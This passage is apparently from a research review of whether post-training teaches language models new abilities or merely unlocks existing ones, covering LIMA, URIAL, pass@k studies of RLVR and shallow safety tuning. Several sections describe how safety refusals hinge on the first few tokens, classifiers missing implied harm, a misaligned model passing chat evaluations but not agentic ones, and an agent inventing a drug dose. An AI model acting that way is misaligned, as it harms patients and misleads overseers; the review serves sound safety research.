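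The choice of models also mattered. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more base models using MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat questions. The prompted base models scored lower than the official instruction-tuned versions, except for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. The prompted models did much worse on the second turn, probably because URIAL's examples contain only one turn. Adding longer conversations to the prompt might fix this, so the second-turn drop is weak evidence that instruction tuning taught the models something new.

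Lin and colleagues also compared base and post-trained models token by token. They had the post-trained model write an answer, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far and checked how highly it ranked the post-trained model's next token. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Most of the tokens it ranked lower expressed style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". In an answer about the smallest dog breed, the base model already ranked "Chihuahua" first.

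This result is striking, but the method favors agreement because the base model only continues a text that the post-trained model has begun and keeps correcting. Lin and colleagues found that the two models agree more as the answer goes on, and they read this as further evidence that the tuning is superficial. But we would also expect this pattern if the early tokens settle how the answer will go.

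Two models can also agree on most tokens yet differ greatly in how often they succeed. Suppose a mathematical solution has 100 tokens, the base model has a 99% chance of choosing each one acceptably, and any slip ruins the result. The base model will solve the problem only 37% of the time. Most slips in a chat answer do no harm, so token agreement is a much better guide to quality there.

### Exams that suit a base model

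The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) includes an early comparison on tasks with right answers. OpenAI tested the GPT-4 base model and the RLHF-trained version on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, from law school admission to wine tasting. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that post-training does not substantially alter the base model's capability.

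The format suited the base model very well. Each prompt contained solved questions from a similar exam, each with an explanation and an answer letter, so the base model only had to continue the pattern. OpenAI excluded the questions that call for a written answer, because the RLHF model's skill at following instructions probably helped it there. Excluding them is a fair way to test whether RLHF had changed what the model knew, but it also leaves out the tasks on which a base model has the most trouble showing what it knows.

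The two models' averages are equal, but scores on individual exams changed a lot in both directions. The RLHF model scored 13.4 points higher than the base model in chemistry and 13.3 points lower in microeconomics. On the 11 exams where the base model scored below 70%, the RLHF model did 4.7 points better on average, and on the other 17 it did 2.5 points worse. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern even if post-training did not help more where the base model had more room to improve. Some of the exams are also short. The 12-point gain on AMC 12, a mathematics contest with 25 questions, amounts to three questions.

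Because people can prefer an answer for many reasons besides its being correct, the result says little about RLVR.

### When more examples keep helping

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the hypothesis on the kind of task that Zhou and colleagues had left out. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 or until the data ran out. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), coding, instruction following and multi-hop questions, in which the model needs one fact to find the next. To answer "What government position was held by the woman who portrayed Corliss Archer?", for example, the model must first work out that the actress was Shirley Temple.

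They found that the score P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would raise a score of 30% to about 48%. Such a law has to fail eventually, because no score can exceed 100%, but performance on mathematics and multi-hop questions was still rising well after the first hundred examples. The curves were less regular for instruction following, the task closest to LIMA's.

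Raghavendra and colleagues then ran a more direct check of LIMA. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task itself:

| | Trained on LIMA's examples | Trained on task examples |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| GSM8K, answers that GPT-4o preferred | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-hop questions, correct answers | 21% | 36% |
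| Multi-hop questions, answers that GPT-4o preferred | 20% | 57% |

Raghavendra and colleagues gave GPT-4o the prompt that LIMA used to compare answers. On GSM8K, GPT-4o almost always preferred the model that was usually wrong. So this kind of preference test can't establish that a model has all the capability it needs, at least in mathematics.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data. The number of reasoning errors closely tracked the total number of errors (r² of 0.98 for mathematics), which they take as a sign that better reasoning drove the gains. That correlation is weak evidence, because a wrong answer to a mathematics problem usually contains a reasoning error, so the two counts were bound to move together. The difference in when the two types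 of error stopped falling is more convincing. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a similar division in a model with a billion parameters, where a few examples were enough to teach the form of an answer and RL then improved the reasoning.

These results disprove the idea that a handful of examples always brings a model to its best performance, but they don't show that the later examples gave the model a new ability. A model may need thousands of examples to reliably use a method it already used occasionally. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". GSM8K can't distinguish between the two explanations because models like these already solve some of its problems before fine-tuning.

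The number of examples needed also depends on the model. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 worked solutions and reached 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. Their explanation depends on the model having already learned a great deal of mathematics in pre-training. So the result shows how few examples can be enough to bring out an ability when researchers choose a model that already has much of the relevant knowledge.

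Nathan Lambert rejects the word "superficial" in an Interconnects essay and compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which a team keeps its original chassis and engine but makes the car much faster through aerodynamics and other adjustments. A few thousand examples can greatly improve a model's results on chat evaluations, but these gains do not always carry over to harder tasks. Lambert gives this as the reason Meta would not train its Llama chat models on LIMA's data alone. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) objects to a cruder version of the idea, in which fine-tuning and RLHF lay a removable filter over an unchanged model. Both methods change the weights that hold the model's knowledge.

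Lambert's main evidence that RL unlocks existing skills is how little data it needs. Researchers once fine-tuned models on up to 14.3 million mathematics examples, and RL on a few thousand problems now gives better results. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because RL samples many solutions to each problem and grades each one. The quick progress also comes partly from training on tasks the model could already solve some of the time. When it is unclear whether a skill is new, Lambert suggests it is often safer to assume the model saw it in pre-training. That may be a good working rule for developers, but researchers who use it to interpret experiments are assuming the answer in the disputed cases.

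### The shortest program

Part of the disagreement over the hypothesis arises because Zhou and colleagues never said how to measure "capabilities" or how many examples count as "few". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition that avoids both terms and is based on how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task.

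A task T consists of a set of possible inputs with their probabilities, and a rule for scoring the outputs. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems and the rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The complexity of the task at score δ is the length of the shortest program P that achieves at least that score on average:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90% of school problems from scratch would presumably be enormous, because it would have to understand English and plan a calculation. But suppose the program may also use a language model, whose weights θ are available to it at no cost. The conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with this help:

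C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that, for many complex tasks of practical interest, C(T_δ | θ) is small even at a high score. They see no principled way to choose what counts as "small" or "high", so they plot the whole trade-off between length and score.

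Nobody can compute these minimum lengths exactly, but any working program sets an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues look for short programs in three ways, each based on an earlier argument for the hypothesis:

- **Training data.** The program contains a few examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions. This is LIMA's approach.
- **Parameters.** The program contains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, and attaches it to the model.
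- **Prompts.** The program contains some text to put before each question and leaves the weights alone, as URIAL does.

Examples and prompts take up little room because the program stores them in compressed form and uses the model to unpack them. Text that the model assigns probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so a sentence with probability 1 in 1,000 takes only about 10 bits. The program's length also includes its own code, but not the standard software libraries it calls.

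On GSM8K, the three pre-trained models tested by Vergara-Browne and colleagues scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with minimal prompts. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) brought the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The code for the prompting methods takes up 3,704 bits, so if this program used a prompt, as the best of the very short programs mostly did, the prompt took up fewer than 700 bits. For English to French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The best results on instruction following took a larger program, of slightly over ten million bits (1.25 megabytes). All these programs are far smaller than the 23.7 terabytes of text used to pre-train Olmo3-7B.

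The starting scores are somewhat suspect. As with the Qwen model under the R1 template, Olmo3-32B's jump to 72.2% largely reflects how poorly the minimal prompt worked for it. This hardly matters for the hypothesis, because a few hundred bits of prompt can't contain a method for solving word problems, so the model must already have had one.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also ran their methods on models with random weights. An untrained Olmo3-7B scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pre-trained model, so the fine-tuning data could not have taught the task without pre-training. On instruction following, the untrained model scored up to 26.6%, compared with 68.5% for the pre-trained one. That test checks rules such as "do not use commas", some of which a model can satisfy without understanding them.

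The definition can be used to answer Raghavendra and colleagues, and Lambert, because it includes the target score. A task may need only a short program to reach one score but a much longer one to reach a higher score. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs barely improved on that. A short program can therefore bring a model close to a target score even when no practical amount of data is enough to reach it. This reconciles the two findings but gives up the claim that a few examples are enough for the best performance.

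Chen and colleagues argued in 2025 that learning to reason is not superficial, because retraining only a model's output layer barely improves its score on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond by showing that retraining the output layer is an inefficient method, because it gives longer programs and lower scores than the alternatives. They see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if such a simple change can reach it.

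In this framework, post-training greatly shortens the program a model needs to reach its best score. The pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed about five million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while post-trained models gained almost nothing from programs longer than 10,000 bits. The pre-trained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, reached its best score only with a program of 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the model itself. That figure is probably far too high, because a program could store the compressed training data, which takes up only about 30 million bits, and repeat the training.

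Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that all their lengths are upper bounds, so shorter programs may exist. They also say they can't estimate how long a program would have to be without any model, so they can't measure how much information a model contains about a task. And they note that SmolLM3 and Olmo3 were both post-trained on training data for GSM8K and the instruction-following test, which may partly explain why the post-trained models needed such short programs. To check this, they repeated the comparison on translation and a test of logical inference.

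Using program length to tell unlocking from instilling also has a deeper problem. In the example of the lorn, the invented unit of distance, the model lacks a fact that no prompt can draw out of it. Yet a program can supply that fact in one short sentence, so the task has low conditional complexity and would count in favor of the hypothesis. This happens because program length measures how much information is missing, and even a small missing piece can prevent a model from doing a task.

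Short programs can also be hard to find. A password of 100 random digits takes only 332 bits to write down, but nobody could guess it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, so a task could be "superficial" in their sense even if training needed an impossible number of attempts. Donoway and colleagues propose another way to count the information that training adds, called excess description length.

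### Which tasks could have shown something new

The hypothesis in its 2026 form says that many useful tasks are cheap to unlock. A few successes on important tasks support it, and failures on other tasks leave it standing. People often draw a much stronger conclusion from the same experiments. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes as dominant the view that fine-tuning primarily elicits existing capabilities, and cites the success of about 1,000 examples in its support. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, goes further and argues from fine-tuning on few examples that no post-training can bring out what pre-training never put in. To test that, researchers would need tasks that the base model fails under every known prompt. Hardly any of these studies had one:

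| Study | Tasks | What the base model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 300 chat prompts | Not measured |
| Lin and colleagues | 1,000 chat and safety prompts | 4.33 to 4.74 out of 5 with a good prompt |
| OpenAI | 28 multiple-choice exams | 73.7% on average |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Mathematics, coding, instructions, multi-hop questions | Some success on each |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Questions about recent news | 8% to 12% |
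| Vergara-Browne and colleagues | Mathematics, translation, instructions | Up to 72.2% on mathematics with 545 bytes of help |

The news questions come closest. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's knowledge ends, and wrote two questions about each. One asks for the new fact directly, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The other needs one more step, such as who that artist's father is. They then fine-tuned the base model on the events, and did the same with a copy that they had first trained to answer multi-hop questions:

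| Model | Direct questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8% | 12% |
| Base model, fine-tuned on the events | 65% | 37% |
| Multi-hop model | 32% | 27% |
| Multi-hop model, fine-tuned on the events | 81% | 55% |

The direct questions were part of the training data, so the model could answer them by rote. The two-step questions were not, but scores on them still rose by 25 and 28 points, so the model had learned facts from fine-tuning that it could use to answer new questions. This refutes the hypothesis as Raghavendra and colleagues state it, that a model gets its knowledge entirely from pre-training. Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", and learning from a hundred news items is only weak evidence against that version.

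Even this test had a selection problem. The multi-hop model answered 32% of the direct questions before it had seen any of the events, so many of the answers must have been guessable or already known. Raghavendra and colleagues could have removed those questions and measured performance on the rest. The test also covers only facts, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning can teach a skill.

The most suggestive result on skills comes from Vergara-Browne and colleagues. Their best score on GSM8K with the pre-trained SmolLM3, using any method and any length of program, was 58.4%, while the post-trained version reached 82.8%. It is hard to say what caused the 24-point gap. They use "pre-training" for the first stage only, so the comparison seems to cover mid-training on 3.2 trillion tokens as well as post-training, which included synthetic questions based on GSM8K's training set. The pre-trained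 model could already solve more than half of the test, so the extra points may also come from solving the same kinds of problem more reliably.

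## Studies of what safety tuning changes

Many researchers now take it as established that safety tuning is shallow, meaning that it changes little more than the opening words of an answer. This is the safety version of the superficial alignment hypothesis. The evidence for it is good, but nearly all of it comes from one task, refusing openly harmful requests, which base models can already do some of the time.

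### Refusing an openly harmful request

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) tested models on 330 openly harmful instructions, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-tuned model, began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. Starting the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and letting it continue reduced that rate to 2.1%. The same change reduced the rate for the Gemma-7B base model from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models could already continue a refusal, so safety tuning needed to do little more than make them start one.

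Qi and colleagues also measured how far the tuned models' token probabilities had moved from the base models', and found a much larger difference over the first few tokens than later on. They suggest this is because people who write training examples don't write answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. Similarly, in RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training in what to do after one. This helps explain why safety tuning is often fragile.

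*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding. The change from training is then spread across the assessment and peaks near the decision. So shallowness comes at least partly from how developers usually train refusals.

*Base LLMs refuse too*, a forum post, tested three base models and found that they refused an average of 48% of harmful requests but only 3% of harmless ones. This gap shows that the base models already treated the two kinds of request differently. Their chat versions refused 90% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. The researchers also compared 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to find a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. Adding this pattern to the base models raised their refusal rate for harmful requests above 88%.

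LLaMA 1 7B, which predates ChatGPT, still refused about half of the harmful requests, though often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. This suggests that base models can refuse without having learned to do so from ChatGPT transcripts in their training data. A comment under *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that Pythia 12B, an older open model, refused 13% of harmful requests under a plain prompt and 100% under a prompt describing a polite, helpful assistant. Many of Pythia's refusals were similarly incompetent, and the comment gives no figure for harmless requests, so the model may have been refusing nearly everything.

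### A wrapper around a known skill

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for the changes that fine-tuning makes inside a model. Nobody has a full list of what a large language model can do, so they built small models with capabilities they had chosen. In one set-up, they compiled a program directly into a model's weights. In another, they pre-trained a model on strings from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a letter appears.

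A model counts as having a capability here if a linear readout from one of its layers gives the right result for every input the capability applies to, even if the model's final answer is wrong. A capability is strongly relevant to a new task if the model can adapt it to solve that task in general. It is weakly relevant if the adapted version works on the fine-tuning examples but fails elsewhere.

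In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues pre-trained a model to count letters, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count the letter b. They made some of the fine-tuning strings contain exactly one more b than a, so the model could find the answer by counting the a's and adding one. This shortcut fails on ordinary strings, so counting a's is only weakly relevant to counting b's. To control whether the model also had a strongly relevant capability, they made b the letter to count in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the pre-training examples for the counting task.

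When b had been rare in pre-training, the fine-tuned model usually did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. Removing 5 to 15 neurons brought back its ability to count a's and made it worse at the new task. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity) could usually still recover the number of a's. Jain and colleagues call the small added part a wrapper, which changes how the model uses its old capability without removing it. Further training on the original task restored the old capability in about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that started without it needed 4,500. Where the capability was strongly relevant, 100 to 1,000 steps were enough.

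Jain and colleagues found something similar in small models that write children's stories. The models were pre-trained on stories with plot twists, then fine-tuned with the aim of stopping the twists. When the researchers trained them to write twists again, between 44% and 88% of their stories had one after 30 steps, depending on the fine-tuning method. A control model that had never seen twists reached 31%. These figures are rough, because nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 16 stories.

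Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. Their experiments support this for models that already had a useful capability, which the experimental design ensured. They assume that a pre-trained model is unlikely to lack any capability relevant to the new task, which is reasonable for refusals but disputed for harder skills. In one exception, fine-tuning taught the model to count b's properly even though b had been very rare in pre-training. This happened when the learning rate was high enough and the shortcut sometimes failed in the fine-tuning data.

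The fine-tuning was also extremely narrow, with one letter to count or one plot device to avoid. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues warned that such models are poor stand-ins for ordinary chat tuning. They studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on a single theme, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They compared each model's internal activity with that of its original over the first five tokens of random web text. The difference often revealed the theme, even though the text was unrelated to it. An AI agent given these differences identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only ask the models up to 50 questions.

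Ordinary chat tuning left little or no such trace. Minder and colleagues suspect that narrowly tuned models overfit to whatever all their training examples share. Mixing one part general text with ten parts fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably, though one model then learned the intended false facts less well. These results are a good reason not to assume that chat tuning changes models internally in the same way as narrow tuning, but they don't show that Jain and colleagues were wrong about wrappers.

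### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, studied real chat models instead. They define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can acquire by restyling its tokens, without changing how it processes the relationships between them. Their test uses the structure of a language model. Most of the layers turn the text so far, x, into a list of numbers h(x), and the last layer multiplies that list by a matrix W to score each possible next token:

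scores = W · h(x)

Chen and colleagues froze everything in the base model except W. They then trained an adjustment ΔW so that the scores (W + ΔW) · h(x) would give nearly the same token probabilities as the chat model's, by minimising the KL divergence between the two. Whatever improvement this produces counts as superficial, and whatever is missing counts as deep. These are their results for Llama-2:

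| Test | Model size | Base | Chat | Base with new output layer | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, harm score (lower is better) | 7B | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| | 13B | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Toxigen, toxicity (lower is better) | 7B | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| | 13B | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 7B | 34% | 68% | 66% | 94% |
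| | 13B | 23% | 71% | 55% | 67% |
| GSM8K, correct answers | 7B | 3.7% | 23.0% | 14.0% | 53% |
| | 13B | 6.6% | 32.4% | 22.6% | 62% |

The new output layer recovered the whole gain on harmful requests and toxic language, and a little over half of the gain on school mathematics. In one GSM8K problem that illustrates the shortfall, the base model with the new output layer set out the steps much as the chat model did and correctly calculated the costs of three purchases ($204, $160 and $330), but then added them up to $894 instead of $694.

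Prompting probably accounted for some of the mathematics gain, since URIAL's prompt alone raised the 13-billion-parameter base model's score from 6.6% to 17.7%. Surprisingly, fine-tuning the base models on LIMA's 1,000 examples made their answers to harmful requests slightly worse. The 7-billion-parameter model's harm score rose from 3.84 to 4.63. The base models could evidently either comply or refuse, and the examples affected which they did more often.

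Whether a linear change can recover a behavior is a poor test of whether the behavior is superficial. A linear change can be large, since the output layer of Llama-2-7B alone has about 131 million parameters. If a linear change fails to recover the behavior, that doesn't show that the missing part is deep. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that a transformer's internal representations preserve all the information in its input, so a linear readout tests how easy that information is to reach. A slightly more complex change may well have brought out an existing ability in the base model to add 204, 160 and 330.

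Success is more informative than failure here because the new output layer could only use distinctions that the frozen layers already made. For it to refuse harmful requests and still answer mathematics questions, the base model must have represented the difference in a form the new layer could use. But AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so it can't show whether the model would also refuse innocent questions that merely sound dangerous.

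Another limitation is that scores on both safety tests are at the floor, so they can't show whether one model is safer than another on harder cases. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) had the same problem when comparing models whose pre-training had handled unsafe material differently. After instruction tuning with about 10% refusal examples, all of them almost never complied with harmful requests on standard benchmarks, and the paper calls this apparent agreement misleading. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of models that had gone through the same safety tuning and behaved alike. Dangerous concepts were generally still more accessible in the models that had been trained on harmful material before the tuning.

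### Requests that take judgement

When a request is openly harmful, a model only has to decide whether to refuse, and the first few words of its answer usually settle that. Other tasks require more. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Refusing would be unhelpful and guessing would be dangerous, so the agent has to notice that the dose is missing, check the records or ask, and stay careful over several steps. If safety tuning ever instills anything, we should expect to see it in tasks like this.

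In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used 144 tasks from the ToolEmu benchmark, most of them legitimate requests that carry some risk. All 19 open-weight models tested scored poorly on safety, including the four that Plaut went on to train, which their developers had already tuned to be safe in chat. Those four averaged between 1.39 and 1.74 on a scale from 0 to 3. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, made up a new dose of metformin and entered it in the patient's record.

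Plaut then trained the four models on pairs of better and worse attempts at half the tasks and tested them on the other half. The models became much safer, and Qwen now asked the user for the dose. Further training for helpfulness undid only 16% of the safety gain, whereas earlier studies of chat models had often found that later training easily made them less safe. Plaut hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo more.

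Qwen could surely ask a question before the training, so this is probably not a new skill. Plaut collected one attempt per task from each untrained model, which is too few to tell whether it would sometimes have asked. The training also made models less helpful roughly in proportion to how much safer it made them (R² = 0.77), which looks more like added caution than better judgement. A model with better judgement would gather the missing information and then finish the job. None of the trained models reliably learned to do this, although the training data contained examples of it. The study covers one benchmark, one training method and four fairly small models, so other training might succeed.

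There is better evidence that acting safely is hard to learn from examples. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained a Llama model with a billion parameters to imitate GPT-5.2 at office tasks in customer-management software. In one version GPT-5.2 had safety instructions, such as to warn the user about an invalid email address, and in the other it had none. The figures measure how far the small model's actions were from its teacher's:

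| Teacher | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| With safety instructions | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Without safety instructions | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The small model learned both behaviors about equally well on familiar tasks. On new tasks, its error rose by 57% when it had learned from the safe teacher and by 7% when it had learned from the other teacher. If the training had simply unlocked a general habit of acting safely, we would expect that habit to carry over to new tasks much better.

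Slutzky and colleagues argue that the difficulty lies partly in safety itself, because the safe way to do a task can change sharply when the task changes slightly. They prove a version of this for a simple control problem, using the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the correct behavior and the change in the task that caused it. A relationship with a higher constant is generally harder to learn from examples. Under some technical conditions, the constant with safety requirements is at least a certain multiple of the constant without them. That multiple can be very large, but it can also be below one, and then the theorem does not guarantee that safety requirements raise the constant. In simulations, the safe version always had the higher constant.

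GPT-5.2 needed only instructions in its prompt to act as the safe teacher, while the small model struggled to learn the behavior even from demonstrations. A study of safety tuning on this task could therefore conclude either that tuning brings out an existing ability or that it has to teach a new one, depending on which model the study started from.

Subtle harm is also a mixed case. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested safety classifiers, models that flag dangerous requests, on instructions to a robot. They caught 92% to 98% of the instructions that stated a harmful purpose bluntly. When the harm was only implied, most of them caught 2% or less, though people recognised it in 82% of the least explicit instructions. Simple probes of the language models underlying the robot controllers could separate harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly. The classifiers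 may therefore only have needed better training to use the available information, although their failure looks like a missing skill.

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) trained classifiers in this way, teaching them to identify what a user really wants before judging the request. This corrected many of the errors left by ordinary fine-tuning, but about 30% of those errors remained under all three methods tested. These are the best place to look for something the models could not do, and the next step would be to sample the base model many times on each.

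The results on agents at least show that chat tests poorly predict safety in longer tasks. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard RLHF made a misaligned model behave well in chat evaluations but not when it worked as an agent.

### Calibration and diversity

RLHF also changes things that base models do well. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and instruction tuning and RLHF worsen their calibration even when accuracy goes up. This is partly because most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

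Because base models start out well calibrated, calibration tests can show damage much more easily than improvement. The damage seems to be mostly reversible. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that preference-tuned models tend to put nearly all their probability on one option, whether or not it is right, and that further fine-tuning restored calibration without hurting performance. This is consistent with RLHF having distorted how the models expressed their knowledge without damaging the knowledge itself.

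Findings on output diversity depend on which outputs researchers count. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reviews studies showing that RLHF makes a model's answers more alike, both when it answers one prompt repeatedly and across different prompts. But it also cites a 2025 study by Shypula and colleagues, who counted only high-quality outputs and found that those from preference-tuned models were more diverse.

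Both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose a base model writes 100 stories with 95 different plots, but only 20 of the stories are readable. After RLHF, it writes 100 readable stories with 40 different plots. The number of plots has fallen from 95 to 40 across all stories, but risen from at most 20 to 40 among readable ones.

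## Base models against their RL-trained versions on public benchmarks

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* provides the best-known evidence that RLVR only unlocks existing abilities. Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at public benchmarks before and after RLVR, and found that the base models usually solved more problems. The finding is solid for the models they tested. But on several of the benchmarks, the base model solved nearly all the problems, which left little room to detect any new abilities from RL.

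### Where the curves cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other teams had trained by RL and released. They used six benchmarks: GSM8K (school problems), MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AMC23 and AIME24 (30 hard competition problems). They also tested code generation on LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and mathematics problems with pictures. The starting models for code and pictures had already been post-trained, so those comparisons show only what RL adds to a post-trained model.

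Both models got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, was 0.6. Each model had 128 attempts at every GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva problem, and 1,024 at every AIME24 and AMC23 problem.

With one attempt per problem, the RL models did better, in one case by nearly 30 points on AIME24. But the base models gained more from extra attempts and overtook the RL models after tens or hundreds of them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. The pattern was the same on code and visual problems.

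On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. This is a very small test, since only seven problems could have shown a gain. The code results are stronger evidence because the starting model solved 23 of a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, leaving more than half where RL could have shown a gain. The trained model solved one of those and failed four that the starting model had solved.

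Yue and colleagues also ran their own training, on 2,000 problems from a competition set called Omni-MATH, and followed it over time. These are the results with GRPO, in percent:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
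| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the trained model was roughly level with the base model at 256 attempts. Reinforce++, one of five other RL algorithms tested, finished slightly ahead of the base model on all three sets. The clear losses in coverage came after step 150. Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones. At 128 prompts a step, 450 steps is about 29 passes over 2,000 problems, so overfitting to this small training set may explain some of the lost coverage.

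The paper also argues from perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged per token (1 is the minimum). On two AIME24 problems, the RL model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most probable solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could already have written them. But because perplexity is an average, it can be low even when a solution contains a few very unlikely steps. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives 990 of them a probability of 100% and the other ten a probability of 1% each. The perplexity is 1.05, yet the base model would write that solution once in 10^20 attempts.

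The comparison with distillation, which means fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, is much better evidence. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat the base model at every number of attempts, while the RL-trained version did not. So the test could detect wider coverage when training produced it, and a lack of unsolved problems can't be the whole reason RL did badly.

Wu and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, once with RL and once with supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, the RL model solved more problems than the fine-tuned model with one attempt per problem (40.8% against 36.0%) but fewer with 256 (55.2% against 66.9%). Across six benchmarks, RL reduced the number of problems solved on four and increased it on two, AIME24 and AIME25. Fine-tuning didn't reduce it on any of the six.

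Yue and colleagues conclude only that current RLVR "does not elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns" and that the trained models' abilities remain bounded by those of their base models. They suggest that RL might go further through better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment. In his conference talk on the paper, Yue limited the claim to RLVR in the open-source community, though he also reported a preliminary test in which the pattern held for Magistral-medium, a model near the frontier at the time.

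### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries 64% of the time. This is an objection to the measure more than to the choice of tasks, although the answers to some tasks are much easier to guess than others. Passing every unit test of a programming problem by luck is nearly impossible, and answers to Minerva problems often have complicated forms that are hard to guess.

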